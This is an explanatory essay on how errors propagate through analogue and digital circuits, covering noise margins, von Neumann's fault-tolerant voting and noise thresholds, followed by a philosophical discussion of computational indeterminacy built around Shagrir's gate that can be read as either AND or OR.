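| 1 | 0.1 V | 32 mV |
| 2 | 10.2 V | 5.9 V |

At unit gain, independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with √n instead of n. At a gain of 2, this cancellation reduces the total much less, because the first stage's error dominates. Nine later stages amplify that error from 10 mV to 5.1 V.

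A gain of 0.5 limits the error to 20 mV however long the chain is, but it also shrinks the signal. After ten stages, inputs of 0 V and 5 V give outputs only about 5 mV apart, so the error can make it impossible to tell which input was applied.

The √n figure is safe only if the errors are independent. Kreinovich, in *Interval Computations and Interval-Related Statistical Techniques*, warns that engineers often know only an upper limit on each error and then assume that the errors are independent and evenly spread within that limit. For 10,000 unit-gain stages with a limit of 10 mV each, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 V, while the worst case is 100 V. Amplifiers from one faulty batch may all err in the same direction, and the total error then approaches the worst case.

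A small error grew in this way in the clock of a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia in 1991. As Hayes (2003) recounts in *A Lucid Interval*, the battery's computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 1/10, which cannot be written exactly in a finite number of binary digits. The stored value was too small by about one ten-millionth. The error always had the same sign, so it grew to a third of a second over four days and contributed to an error of almost 700 metres in the predicted position of an incoming missile. The missile killed 28 soldiers, although Hayes cautions that better arithmetic might not have saved them.

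### Carrying error intervals through a calculation

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. Mieczysław Warmus in Poland, Teruo Sunaga in Japan and Ramon Moore in the United States invented its modern form independently in the 1950s. In Hayes's example, a surveyor knows that a field is between 68 and 72 metres long and between 49 and 51 metres wide, so its area must lie between 3,332 and 3,672 square metres.

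The rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

To multiply two intervals, one computes the four products of their limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. If the meters on the adder's inputs read 2.99 V and 4.98 V and are accurate to 0.01 V, the inputs lie in [2.98, 3.00] and [4.97, 4.99], so their sum lies in [7.95, 7.99]. Multiplying by the gain of 1.001 gives an output between 7.958 V and 7.998 V, which can serve as the input interval for the next stage.

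These limits always contain the true value but are sometimes far too wide. If x lies in [2.98, 3.00], the rule for subtraction puts x − x in [−0.02, 0.02], although the answer is 0. The rule allows the two occurrences of x to take different values. Kreinovich's example is x − x² for x between 0 and 1. The true values run from 0 to 0.25, but step-by-step interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

One remedy is to divide the interval. The function x − x² rises between 0 and 0.5 and falls between 0.5 and 1, so its values at the ends of each half give the exact range. Other functions need finer divisions and more computing time. Kreinovich notes that finding the exact range is NP-hard even for quadratic functions of many variables, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case. Kellison and Hsu also complain that naively combined intervals often grow too wide to be useful.

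For a circuit, whether the wide interval is wrong depends on where the errors arise. If one wire carries x to both inputs of a subtracting circuit, an error in x cancels. If x first passes through two separate unit-gain amplifiers, each up to 10 mV off, the two voltages may differ by as much as 20 mV, and [−0.02, 0.02] is exactly right. Calculating the error of the whole circuit therefore requires knowing how large each error is, how the parts connect and which errors they share.

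### Why the analogue video system fails

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), from an introductory course on computer design, uses a black-and-white picture to illustrate the problem. A circuit scans the picture line by line and turns each point into a voltage, with 0 V for black, 1 V for white and intermediate voltages for greys. Two kinds of block process this signal. A COPY block should output the voltage it receives, and an INVERTING block should turn V into 1 − V, which produces a negative of the picture.

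The lecturer chains together several of these blocks, including an even number of INVERTING blocks. In theory the output should be the original picture, but it is actually slightly blurred and its shades are a little off. Each block adds a small error because of manufacturing variations and its surroundings. If a voltage that should be 0.61 V arrives as 0.62 V, the next block cannot correct it, because 0.62 V is a valid signal for a slightly lighter point.

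Both blocks have a sensitivity of 1, so in the worst case their errors add. Suppose each block adds at most 10 mV and the picture contains only four shades, a third of a volt apart. Matching each output voltage to the nearest shade gives the right answer as long as the total error stays below a sixth of a volt, which allows up to 16 blocks. With 256 shades, the steps are about 4 mV and a single block can produce the wrong shade.

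This limit remains even if we use fewer values and round at the end. The previous section restricted the adder to inputs within 0.2 V of a whole number, and rounding its output then gave the right sum. But the output can be twice as far from a whole number as either input. If 3.2 V stands for 3 and 2.2 V for 2, the adder outputs about 5.4 V, which rounds correctly to 5. If a second adder then adds 1.2 V, which stands for 1, the result is about 6.6 V, which rounds to 7 instead of 6. To prevent this, the error has to be reduced between the two additions.

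### Stricter limits for outputs than for inputs

Logic gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as NOT and AND on the digits 0 and 1, reduce the error at every step. MIT OpenCourseWare develops the voltage limits needed for this in three stages. The first stage uses one threshold and counts every voltage below it as 0 and every voltage above it as 1, but voltages close to the threshold are hard to classify without slow and expensive circuits. The second uses two thresholds, with a forbidden zone between them in which a gate need not behave in any particular way. However, if a gate outputs a 0 just below the lower threshold, a little noise on the wire can push the voltage into the forbidden zone. The third stage therefore sets stricter limits for outputs than for inputs.

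Transistor–transistor logic (TTL), a family of chips that became widespread in the 1960s, uses four such limits. Texas Instruments lists them in the data sheet for its SN7400 chip, which contains NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1.

| Digit | Voltage a gate may output | Voltage the next gate must accept | Noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.4 V | at most 0.8 V | 0.4 V |
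| 1 | at least 2.4 V | at least 2.0 V | 0.4 V |

The noise margin is the largest disturbance a signal can undergo between two gates and still be read correctly. Joining a NAND gate's two inputs makes it an inverter, a gate that realises NOT. If each wire in a long chain of these inverters can raise or lower the voltage by 0.39 V, a 0 that the first gate outputs at 0.4 V may reach the second at 0.79 V. That is still a valid 0, so the second gate outputs at least 2.4 V. The next wire may lower this to 2.01 V, which is still a valid 1, so the third gate outputs at most 0.4 V. This is no higher than the first gate's output, so the same argument applies to each later pair of gates.

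With unit-gain amplifiers, ten such disturbances could add up to 3.9 V. In the chain of inverters, each gate removes one disturbance before the next disturbance arrives. Such a gate is a restoring component, meaning that its output is closer to the ideal output than its input was to the ideal input.

A disturbance of more than 0.4 V does not always cause a wrong digit. Texas Instruments gives typical output levels of 0.2 V for a 0 and 3.4 V for a 1, so most signals can tolerate a larger disturbance. The margins for 0 and 1 can also differ. In lecture slides from Purdue University, Shelton (2015) lists outputs for a related family, 74LS, of at most 0.5 V for a 0 and at least 2.7 V for a 1. With the same input limits, its margins are 0.3 V and 0.7 V, and a designer has to plan for the smaller one.

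### Why a restoring gate needs gain

Amplification stops errors in logic gates, even though a gain of 2 made them much worse in the earlier example. MIT OpenCourseWare explains why a gate with positive noise margins must have a gain above 1 somewhere. As the input to a TTL inverter rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, the output must fall from at least 2.4 V to at most 0.4 V. The output changes by at least 2 V while the input changes by 1.2 V, so somewhere in the forbidden zone the output must change at least 1.67 times as fast as the input.

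The gain can't be this high everywhere, because the output has to fit into the same range of voltages as the input. The curve is steep in the middle and flatter towards the ends. Small differences between two valid 0s therefore shrink, while the steep part keeps 0s and 1s far apart. A circuit built only from resistors, capacitors and inductors can't do this, because its response is linear, with the same slope at every voltage. The adder's amplifiers also respond linearly within their range, so they pass errors on.

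The error bound for n stages is of little use here. With L = 1.67, δ = 0.39 V and ten stages, it exceeds 90 V in a circuit with a 5 V supply. The bound is so large because it applies the steepest gain at every stage, but valid signals settle only on the flatter parts of the curve.

Restoration does not require the voltages to follow a precise formula. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction Worksheet* describes an imaginary gate made from Charles River sludge. When either input is below 1 V, its output is above 2.5 V. When both inputs are above 2 V, its output is below 0.5 V. Otherwise the output is generally unpredictable and differs from one gate to the next. The gate works as a NAND gate if inputs of at most 1 V and outputs of at most 0.5 V count as 0, and inputs of at least 2 V and outputs of at least 2.5 V count as 1. These thresholds give it noise margins of 0.5 V. Knowing the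 exact function from its input voltages to its output voltage would not help an engineer connect it to other gates.

### Rules for connecting gates

MIT OpenCourseWare requires a digital component to produce valid outputs from valid inputs, to have a table that gives the output digit for every combination of input digits, and to have a limit on how long its output takes to settle. It calls these requirements the static discipline. When such components are connected, the course requires each input to be connected to exactly one output, to an input of the whole system or to a constant voltage, and it allows no loops in the connections.

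Any circuit that follows these rules itself obeys the static discipline. Since it has no loops, one can work through its components in order, starting with those whose inputs are known, and look up each output digit in the component's table without knowing the exact voltages. The whole circuit can then serve as a component in a larger one.

Delays still add up, even though voltage errors do not. Under the test conditions for the SN7400, a gate takes at most 22 nanoseconds when its output rises and at most 15 when it falls. In a chain of ten inverters, the outputs alternate between rising and falling, so the final digit may take up to 185 nanoseconds to settle. Reading it sooner may give the wrong answer even if every gate works.

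The number of inputs connected to an output also matters. Texas Instruments guarantees an output of at most 0.4 V as long as the gate absorbs no more than 16 milliamperes. Each connected input can supply up to 1.6 milliamperes, so one output can serve ten inputs. An eleventh might raise the voltage above the limit, even though every gate passed its test.

### When gates fail at random

Noise margins do not protect against a gate that outputs the wrong digit. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) took up this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on lectures at the California Institute of Technology and printed in 1956. He assumed that every gate fails with the same probability, e, and that each failure is independent of everything else.

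Von Neumann began with a memory that keeps a binary digit by passing it round a loop, with a probability e of flipping it in each cycle. After s cycles, the probability that the digit is still right is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ. If e is 1%, this is 91% after 10 cycles but only 57% after 100. He pointed out that in the long run the memory's content becomes irrelevant rather than wrong, because it no longer depends on the digit that was stored.

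He proposed running three copies of a circuit and feeding their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs the digit that at least two of its three inputs carry. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η), and the probability that all three are wrong is η³. The probability that at least two are wrong is therefore 3η² − 2η³.

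The majority gate can fail as well. Its output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and it works, or if most inputs are right and it fails. The new error probability is therefore

η′ = (1 − e)(3η² − 2η³) + e(1 − 3η² + 2η³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3η² − 2η³).

To see where repeated voting leads, we look for values of η that a vote leaves unchanged. One is η = ½, where the signal is worthless. Setting η′ = η and dividing out this solution leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

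η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))).

These solutions are real only if e is at most 1/6, and at 1/6 both equal ½. If e is below 1/6, voting moves any starting error below ½ towards the smaller solution, which is roughly e + 3e². If e is 1/6 or more, every starting error moves towards ½. The table shows how an initial error of 20% changes over five rounds of voting.

| Rounds of voting | Error if gates fail 1% of the time | Error if gates fail 20% of the time |
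|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 1.07% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 1.03% | 37.2% |

With gates that fail 1% of the time, the error settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate's own failures always reach the output. Like the voltage of a TTL gate, the error returns to a fixed level after each step instead of accumulating.

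The calculation assumes that the three inputs fail independently. If a dip in the power supply flips all three, the majority gate outputs the wrong digit. Shared errors helped in x − x, where they cancelled, but they are the worst kind for a majority vote. Von Neumann acknowledged that dependent failures would be more realistic, but used the simpler assumption of independence in his analysis.

### What reliability costs

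A useful circuit must also compute, and the inputs to a computing gate won't always agree. When the gate combines three different signals, an error in any of them may spoil its output, so the probability of a wrong output can rise to e + 3η. Von Neumann alternated such gates with votes and found that his construction works only if e is below about 0.73%. To keep the votes independent, it also needs three separate copies of everything before each vote. The number of gates therefore triples with each step in the longest path through the circuit. For ten steps the factor is about 59,000, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

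His second design replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and for 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction, much like a voltage in the forbidden zone. After each computing step, the bundle passes through restoring gates that reduce the share of wrong wires.

This design works for gates that fail less than about 1.07% of the time, and the chance of a malfunction falls very quickly as the bundles grow. For NAND gates that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann estimated the chance of malfunction at 2.7% with 1,000 wires and less than one in a billion with 10,000. He also considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds, which would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. The final error can be smaller than e because no single gate produces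 the output, but whoever reads the bundle must also avoid relying on a single gate that also fails with probability e.

Later researchers asked how unreliable gates can be before every design fails. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) gives the exact threshold for gates with two inputs, and reports earlier results by Bruce Hajek, Timothy Weller, William Evans, Leonard Schulman and others for gates with an odd number of inputs. These exact thresholds are for formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place. The last column gives a limit for circuits in general.

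| Inputs per gate | Formulas can compute any function if gates fail less often than | No circuit can compute every function if gates fail at least this often |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

For three inputs, the threshold is 1/6, the same value von Neumann found for voting alone, so better designs have raised the tolerable error rate from 0.73% all the way to that limit. Above the threshold, a formula can still compute functions of a few inputs, but not of arbitrarily many. Unger conjectures that his threshold of 8.9% also holds for circuits in general, which would close the gap in the table's first row.

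Making only some of the gates reliable may not help. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) considers formulas built from AND gates and XOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs differ. It proves that these formulas cannot compute functions of arbitrarily many inputs if the AND gates fail more than 1/6 of the time, however rarely the XOR gates fail. Letting each wire carry more than two values can help. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) finds that two-input gates tolerate failure rates of up to 1/6 when each wire can carry three values.

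The limits for general circuits follow from how much information gets through a noisy gate. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, reworks a proof by Evans and Schulman that a gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information about any one input to the circuit. At e = 1% the fraction is 96%, but after a single path of 100 gates less than 2% can remain. More paths can compensate for this loss, since a gate with k inputs can combine k of them, but only while k(1 − 2e)² is greater than 1.

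Even below this limit, a noisy circuit must be deeper than a perfect one, meaning that its signals must pass through more gates in a row. For functions with many inputs, Sun's formula gives a minimum increase in depth of 4% when three-input gates fail 1% of the time and 68% when they fail 10% of the time. Actual designs may need far more depth than this.

### What composition requires of the definition

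For a single adder, it was enough to compare the output with the function's value for the input it received. In a chain, an input may already be wrong, and the output should match the function's value for the intended input. A definition for chains therefore needs an input tolerance as well as an output tolerance. For every admissible intended value x, and every actual input within the input tolerance of x, the output must lie within the output tolerance of f(x). The chain can be of any length if f(x) is always an admissible input for the next part and the output tolerance plus the noise on the connecting wire never exceeds that part's input tolerance.

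TTL gates meet this condition, because 0.4 V plus a disturbance of 0.4 V is 0.8 V. A component that copies a continuous signal cannot meet it. Suppose the component accepts inputs up to 0.2 V away from the intended voltage and must output a voltage within 0.1 V of it. If 1.00 V and 1.30 V are both possible intended values, an actual input of 1.15 V might stand for either. The output would then have to lie within 0.1 V of both, which is impossible. Restoring a signal without shrinking it requires gaps between the intended values. Dehghani's demand for well-separated values therefore matters even more for chains than for single devices. An analogue chain can still realise a composed function, but its tolerance must grow with its length.

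If gates fail at random, no voltage tolerance is enough, because a failed gate may output a valid voltage for the wrong digit. The definition then has to state how often the output must be right and which failures are independent.

How we measure mismatch also matters. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show this with models that replace a detailed description of a system with a simpler one. Their example predicts a room's temperature from the settings of two air conditioners, and they simplify it by ignoring first one air conditioner and then the other. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the final model's error relative to the original is 1.52, more than twice their sum. This can't happen with voltage differences,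 because the difference between two voltages is never larger than the sum of the differences along the way. Rischel and Weichwald propose a measure with the same property, which gives 0.2 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 overall.

Even a suitable measure gives a reliable total only if each part is tested under the conditions it meets in the whole. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that the total error across a series of simplified models is at most the sum of their errors, but assumes that the interventions used to test one level match those used at the next. Without this match, the total can exceed the sum. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) constructs a model in which the steps from X to Y and from Y to Z each have zero error, but the step from X to Z does not. Similarly, an SN7400 gate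 tested with ten inputs on its output may fail with eleven, so its admissible range must include the load on its output as well as the voltages at its inputs.

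## A gate that is both AND and OR: how voltages are grouped into digits

The TTL chips in the previous section keep two bands of voltage apart, one for 0 and one for 1. Shagrir describes a gate that keeps three bands apart. If both inputs are above 5 V, its output is above 5 V. If both are below 2.5 V, its output is below 2.5 V. For any other pair of inputs, its output lies between 2.5 V and 5 V. To use this gate with binary digits, we have to count two of the three bands as the same digit. The gate realises AND if the lower two bands count as 0, and it realises OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, if the upper two count as 1. Philosophers use the term computational indeterminacy for cases like this, in which one physical device realises several functions equally well.

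### Two truth tables for one gate

The table below uses 1 V, 4 V and 8 V as examples of low, middle and high voltages. The order of the inputs makes no difference. Only the high band counts as 1 when the cut is at 5 V, but the middle band does too when the cut is at 2.5 V.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Digits with the cut at 5 V | Digits with the cut at 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V, 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
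| 1 V, 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1 V, 8 V | 4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V, 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V, 8 V | 4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 8 V, 8 V | 8 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Leaving out the repetitions gives two ordinary truth tables.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output with the cut at 5 V (AND) | Output with the cut at 2.5 V (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
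| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both groupings make the square commute exactly, but not every grouping does. If the low and high bands count as 0 and the middle band as 1, inputs of 1 V and 1 V give 0, while inputs of 1 V and 8 V give 1, although both pairs stand for 0 and 0. The gate differs importantly from Putnam's rock, for which any grouping would work. The gate's groups also consist of neighbouring voltages, and it would respond in the same way to untried inputs. Shagrir points out that both readings therefore satisfy Chalmers's conditions for implementation.

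The cut has to be the same throughout a circuit, because one gate's output is the next gate's input. Four of these gates in a row can be read as four ANDs or four ORs, but not as AND, OR, AND, OR. Shagrir therefore adds a second kind of gate, whose output lies in the same band as the lower of its two inputs. This gate realises AND with either cut. If the two kinds alternate, starting with the second, the four-gate circuit is four ANDs with the cut at 5 V, and AND, OR, AND, OR with the cut at 2.5 V.

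Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, applies the same idea to a small adding circuit. To add two binary digits, one can use an XOR gate for the last digit of the sum and an AND gate for the digit to carry. Shagrir combines his original gate with one that realises XOR with the higher cut and OR with the lower. When both inputs are high, the two outputs are high and middle. With the higher cut, they represent 10, binary for two, so the circuit has added 1 and 1. With the lower cut, the same voltages represent 11, and the circuit is a pair of OR gates.

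### Swapping the labels

We can also get two functions from one gate without moving any cut. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) consider a gate with a low band from 0.2 to 0.7 V and a high band from 1.0 to 1.5 V. Its output is high only if both inputs are high. If high stands for true and low for false, the gate realises AND. If low stands for true and high for false, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the gate realises OR. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

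Logicians call two functions duals if swapping true and false turns one into the other. NOT and von Neumann's majority vote are their own duals, so the swap doesn't change them. Among functions of n binary digits, only one in 2^(2^(n−1)) is its own dual, which is one in 4 for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five.

Relabelling also affects devices without digits. If x volts on the earlier adder stands for the number 2^x, inputs of 2 V and 3 V stand for 4 and 8. The output of 5 V stands for 32, so the adder multiplies. Slide rules multiply in the same way, by adding lengths that stand for logarithms.

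Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that moving the cut and swapping the labels raise separate problems. They distinguish functional indeterminacy, which is doubt about which physical states belong together, from interpretative indeterminacy, which is doubt about what the resulting groups stand for. Of the two changes, only moving the cut affects which voltages share a digit. In Shagrir's gate, 4 V shares a digit with 1 V under one reading and with 8 V under the other.

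The original gate obscures this difference because AND and OR are duals. The difference is clearer in the gate that is both XOR and OR. Three of the four rows in OR's truth table have the same output, while XOR's outputs split two and two, so no swap of labels can turn one into the other.

Philosophers disagree about how much the labels matter. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks only the grouping poses a real problem, since relabelling doesn't change how a device works. *Computational Individuation* argues that labels matter a great deal to anyone who defines computation purely by structure. If structure cannot distinguish AND from OR, the argument goes, it cannot distinguish 0 from 1 either, and there is only one binary digit, which is absurd. This goes too far, because in the gate with two bands, one low input is enough to make the output low, but one high input isn't enough to make it high. The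 bands therefore play different roles whatever anyone calls them. If every AND gate in a circuit had an OR gate as its counterpart, the circuit might be perfectly symmetrical, but it would still have two separate bands with matching roles.

### Do noise margins remove the choice?

The bands in Shagrir's first version touch, so a small disturbance can push a voltage from one into the next. His 2022 version has gaps between the bands, and the gate can still be read as either AND or OR. Both readings also remain possible with noise margins, which require outputs to stay within stricter limits than inputs. For example, the gate might accept inputs from 0 to 2 V, from 3 to 4.5 V and from 5.5 to 10 V, but produce outputs only from 0.4 to 1.6 V, from 3.4 to 4.1 V and from 5.9 to 9.6 V.

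| Reading | Highest output for 0 | Highest accepted input for 0 | Lowest output for 1 | Lowest accepted input for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4.1 V | 4.5 V | 5.9 V | 5.5 V |
| OR | 1.6 V | 2.0 V | 3.4 V | 3.0 V |

Every noise margin is 0.4 V, as in TTL, so a chain of these gates can be any length under either reading.

Noise margins still limit where the voltages can be divided into two digits. They rule out a cut at 4 V, which would run through the middle band, because the gate does not reliably preserve differences within a band. An ordinary TTL gate restores signals to only two levels, so only one cut fits it, although people can still swap the labels 0 and 1. Shagrir's gate restores signals to three levels, so two cuts fit it.

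The two readings also have different forbidden zones. Suppose that when an input crosses a gap, the output stays within the range between the neighbouring levels. An input of 2.5 V is then harmless under the AND reading, because it can only lead to an output between low and middle, which still counts as 0. Under the OR reading, 2.5 V is not a valid input. The reverse holds at 5 V. If the wires sometimes carry 2.5 V but never 5 V, the gate is reliable as an AND gate but not as an OR gate. This gives an engineer a physical reason to prefer the AND reading, but that reason depends on which signals the gate receives.

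Fresco and colleagues give a more general reason why noise doesn't remove indeterminacy. They cite Daniel Dennett's observation that the physical facts don't determine which changes are signal and which are interference. Someone who uses Shagrir's gate for AND can treat the difference between 1 V and 4 V as harmless variation within the digit 0, while someone who uses it for OR treats that difference as the signal.

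### One function with three values

One way out is to treat the low, middle and high bands as three separate values instead of grouping them into two digits. The gate then realises a single three-valued function, from which we can derive both truth tables. In Scheutz's theory, this function describes the gate's characteristic automaton. But AND and OR are no more complex than that automaton, so the gate implements them too. Shagrir can therefore accept Scheutz's theory and keep his example.

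Dimitri Coelho Mollo goes further and identifies a device's computation with its most detailed functional description. In his view, a gate with three stable levels is never computationally equivalent to one with two, and AND and OR belong to a separate, logical description. The advantage is that nobody has to choose between AND and OR, and the three-valued table predicts the gate's behaviour more fully than either truth table.

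Shagrir objects that it separates devices that scientists and engineers would treat as computing the same thing. If a factory made sensors that work by realising AND, and someone later discovered that a few of them had a third level that nobody uses, hardly anyone would say that those few had been computing something else all along. The most detailed description may also keep changing. If a gate turned out to respond differently to voltages below 1 V and voltages from 1.5 to 3 V, it would have four values instead of three. Joe Dewhurst, who identifies the computation with the physical structure itself, concedes that in the extreme case no two devices would compute the same thing.

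These difficulties arise only if each device must perform exactly one computation. An inspector at the factory can say that all the sensors realise AND, and that some also realise a three-valued function.

### Where the output goes

On the mechanistic view, what a device computes depends on what it contributes to the larger system. Piccinini therefore looks at what the device interacts with, such as a keyboard and a display, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If Shagrir's gate controls a robotic arm that moves only when the output is high, the gate computes AND.

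Shagrir replies that the arm may also have three responses. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes an arm that turns by less than 45 degrees for a low output, by 45 to 90 degrees for a middle one and by more than 90 degrees for a high one. The gate and arm fit OR if the middle turn counts as a movement and AND if it doesn't, so how we group the voltages now depends on how we group the angles. Piccinini answers that devices usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses every distinction they can make, because extra distinctions cost money to build. This would make the gate three-valued. Fresco and colleagues object that a computer's arithmetic unit has more inputs than most of its operations need, and that evolution does not guarantee economical designs.

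Sometimes the component connected to a gate's output determines which function the gate computes. Suppose the gate receives only 1 V or 8 V on each input, and its output controls a lamp that lights above 5 V. The lamp lights only if both inputs are high, so it shows their AND. A lamp that lights above 2.5 V would show their OR. An investigator can measure these physical thresholds without asking what anyone intended. But an engineer can connect both lamps to the same gate, and the gate's surroundings then support both functions at once.

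When a device and its immediate surroundings don't determine which function it computes, Fresco and colleagues propose looking beyond them to teleofunctions, which are effects that help to explain why a part exists. For example, pumping blood is a teleofunction of the heart, but making a thumping noise is not. Fresco and colleagues imagine a species of plankton with two light sensors. It drifts when both sensors are dark, swims upward when both are in bright light, and moves sideways in every other case. If the system evolved because swimming up in bright light leads to food, it computes AND. If it evolved because moving in any light takes the animal away from competitors, it computes OR. If different parts of the animal evolved to use the output for each purpose, the system computes both.

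This has some odd consequences, which Fresco and colleagues accept. Shagrir suggested a case in which one animal has an evolved part that uses the OR output, and another has an exact duplicate of that part which arose by chance. The two animals are physically identical, but the light system computes OR only in the first. If some of the plankton moved to a new habitat where nothing depended on the system's output, the system would stop computing there without any physical change. Whether a system realises a function does not depend on its evolutionary history in this way, because the inputs and outputs stay the same.

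The example is also compatible with the three-valued function. Fresco and colleagues describe the sideways movement in dim light as random exploration. If exploring helps the animal survive, evolution may have favoured all three responses, and we could then not use evolutionary history to identify the function as either AND or OR.

### What the voltages represent

According to the semantic view, which Shagrir and Mark Sprevak defend, a device's computation depends on what its states represent. Suppose the gate is part of a machine that sorts fruit. If low and middle outputs both stand for apples and high ones for oranges, it computes AND. If only low outputs stand for apples, it computes OR. The computation depends on which voltages stand for the same thing, so it would not change if they stood for other fruit, or for green and red.

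In Shagrir's view, the gate implements both functions regardless of representation, and representation selects the one it computes in a given context. He argues for this by elimination. Scientists may classify the same device by different functions when it performs different tasks, so something must determine which function is relevant. The voltages alone cannot, because they fit both functions. He argues that the device's surroundings, described without reference to representation, don't always determine it either.

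In one of Shagrir's examples, middle and high outputs stand for oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. OR explains how the machine sorts the fruit, and AND explains when the arm moves. He concludes that representation helps determine the computation, because scientists count explanations of tasks like sorting as computational. But the example fits just as well with the view that the gate computes both functions, each of which explains something different.

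Piccinini objects that the semantic view makes some theories of the mind circular. If a theory explains representation partly in terms of computation, it cannot also use representation to decide what a system computes. Shagrir replies that such a theory must explain the relevant representations in some other way. Fresco and colleagues add that philosophers have no agreed account of representation. This hardly matters for the fruit sorter, because its designer can say what the voltages stand for. A nerve cell has no designer, and if its signals get their meaning only from how other cells respond, the difficulty with the arm's three movements may return.

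### Accepting several functions at once

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf do not regard indeterminacy as a problem to be solved. They speculate that a brain with limited resources might benefit from it by using the same cells for several tasks. But they also think it adds a step to explanations in neuroscience. A researcher who finds that a cell's behaviour fits AND still needs a reason to prefer AND to OR, and may have to look for that reason in neighbouring cells. Similarly, researchers can describe a neuron that helps locusts detect approaching objects as adding its inputs, or as multiplying numbers by adding their logarithms. Saying only that it does one or the other would be true but would end the investigation too early.

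In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, on Brains Blog, the philosopher André Curtis-Trudel compares computing with counting. The same pile of cardboard is fifty-two cards and one deck, and neither number is arbitrary once someone has said what to count. He concludes that scientists can have good reasons to choose one computational description of a system even if many fit it. The comparison suits Shagrir's gate well, because each way of grouping its voltages into digits fixes one truth table. Asking for the gate's function without naming a grouping is like asking "how many?" without saying of what. The comparison suits the rock less well, because labels invented after the event do not help to predict anything.

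### The robust mapping account

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini propose the robust mapping account, which includes a condition meant to exclude the rock without relying on representation or purpose. Kersten (2026) explains in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* that the account begins with requirements much like those of the simple mapping account. The new condition, physical-computational equivalence, requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

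Putnam's rock went through the states ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:06. If we know only that the automaton is in state A, then zero, two, four or six steps may have passed, but if we know that the rock is in total state S2, exactly two have passed. If all seven moments are equally likely, S2 carries two bits more information about the stage of the run than A does, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The rock therefore fails the test if the course of the computation includes how far it has got. If only the future mattered, S2 and A would be equally informative, since B follows in either case.

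Chalmers's device with a record of every input fails more clearly, because its physical state contains much more information about past inputs than the states of the automaton it supposedly implements. Kersten reports that this is why Anderson and Piccinini reject an argument inspired by Chalmers.

The AND reading of Shagrir's gate fails because the output voltage carries more information about the inputs than the digit does. When an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. But Shagrir's gate outputs 1 V only if both inputs were low, which leaves only 0 and 0. The OR reading fails for the same reason, since an output of 8 V shows that both inputs were high, while the digit 1 allows three pairs of inputs. The three-valued reading avoids this problem if voltage differences within a band carry no further information about the inputs.

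By this test, the gate computes its three-valued function but not AND or OR. Exchanging low and high throughout the gate's voltage table leaves the table unchanged but turns the AND reading into the OR reading with its labels swapped. A condition that depends only on amounts of information therefore holds for both readings or for neither. For the same reason, such a condition cannot determine which band of an ordinary two-band gate stands for true.

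In their reply to a commentary in Brains Blog's *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, Anderson and Piccinini say that a system can perform several computations at once if one is embedded in another and each satisfies the equivalence condition. They add that claims of indeterminacy violate the condition. If we take the lamps as its outputs, the gate with two lamps satisfies the condition for both AND and OR. A dark lamp with the 5 V threshold gives exactly as much information about the inputs as a 0 from an AND gate, and a bright lamp with the 2.5 V threshold gives as much as a 1 from an OR gate.

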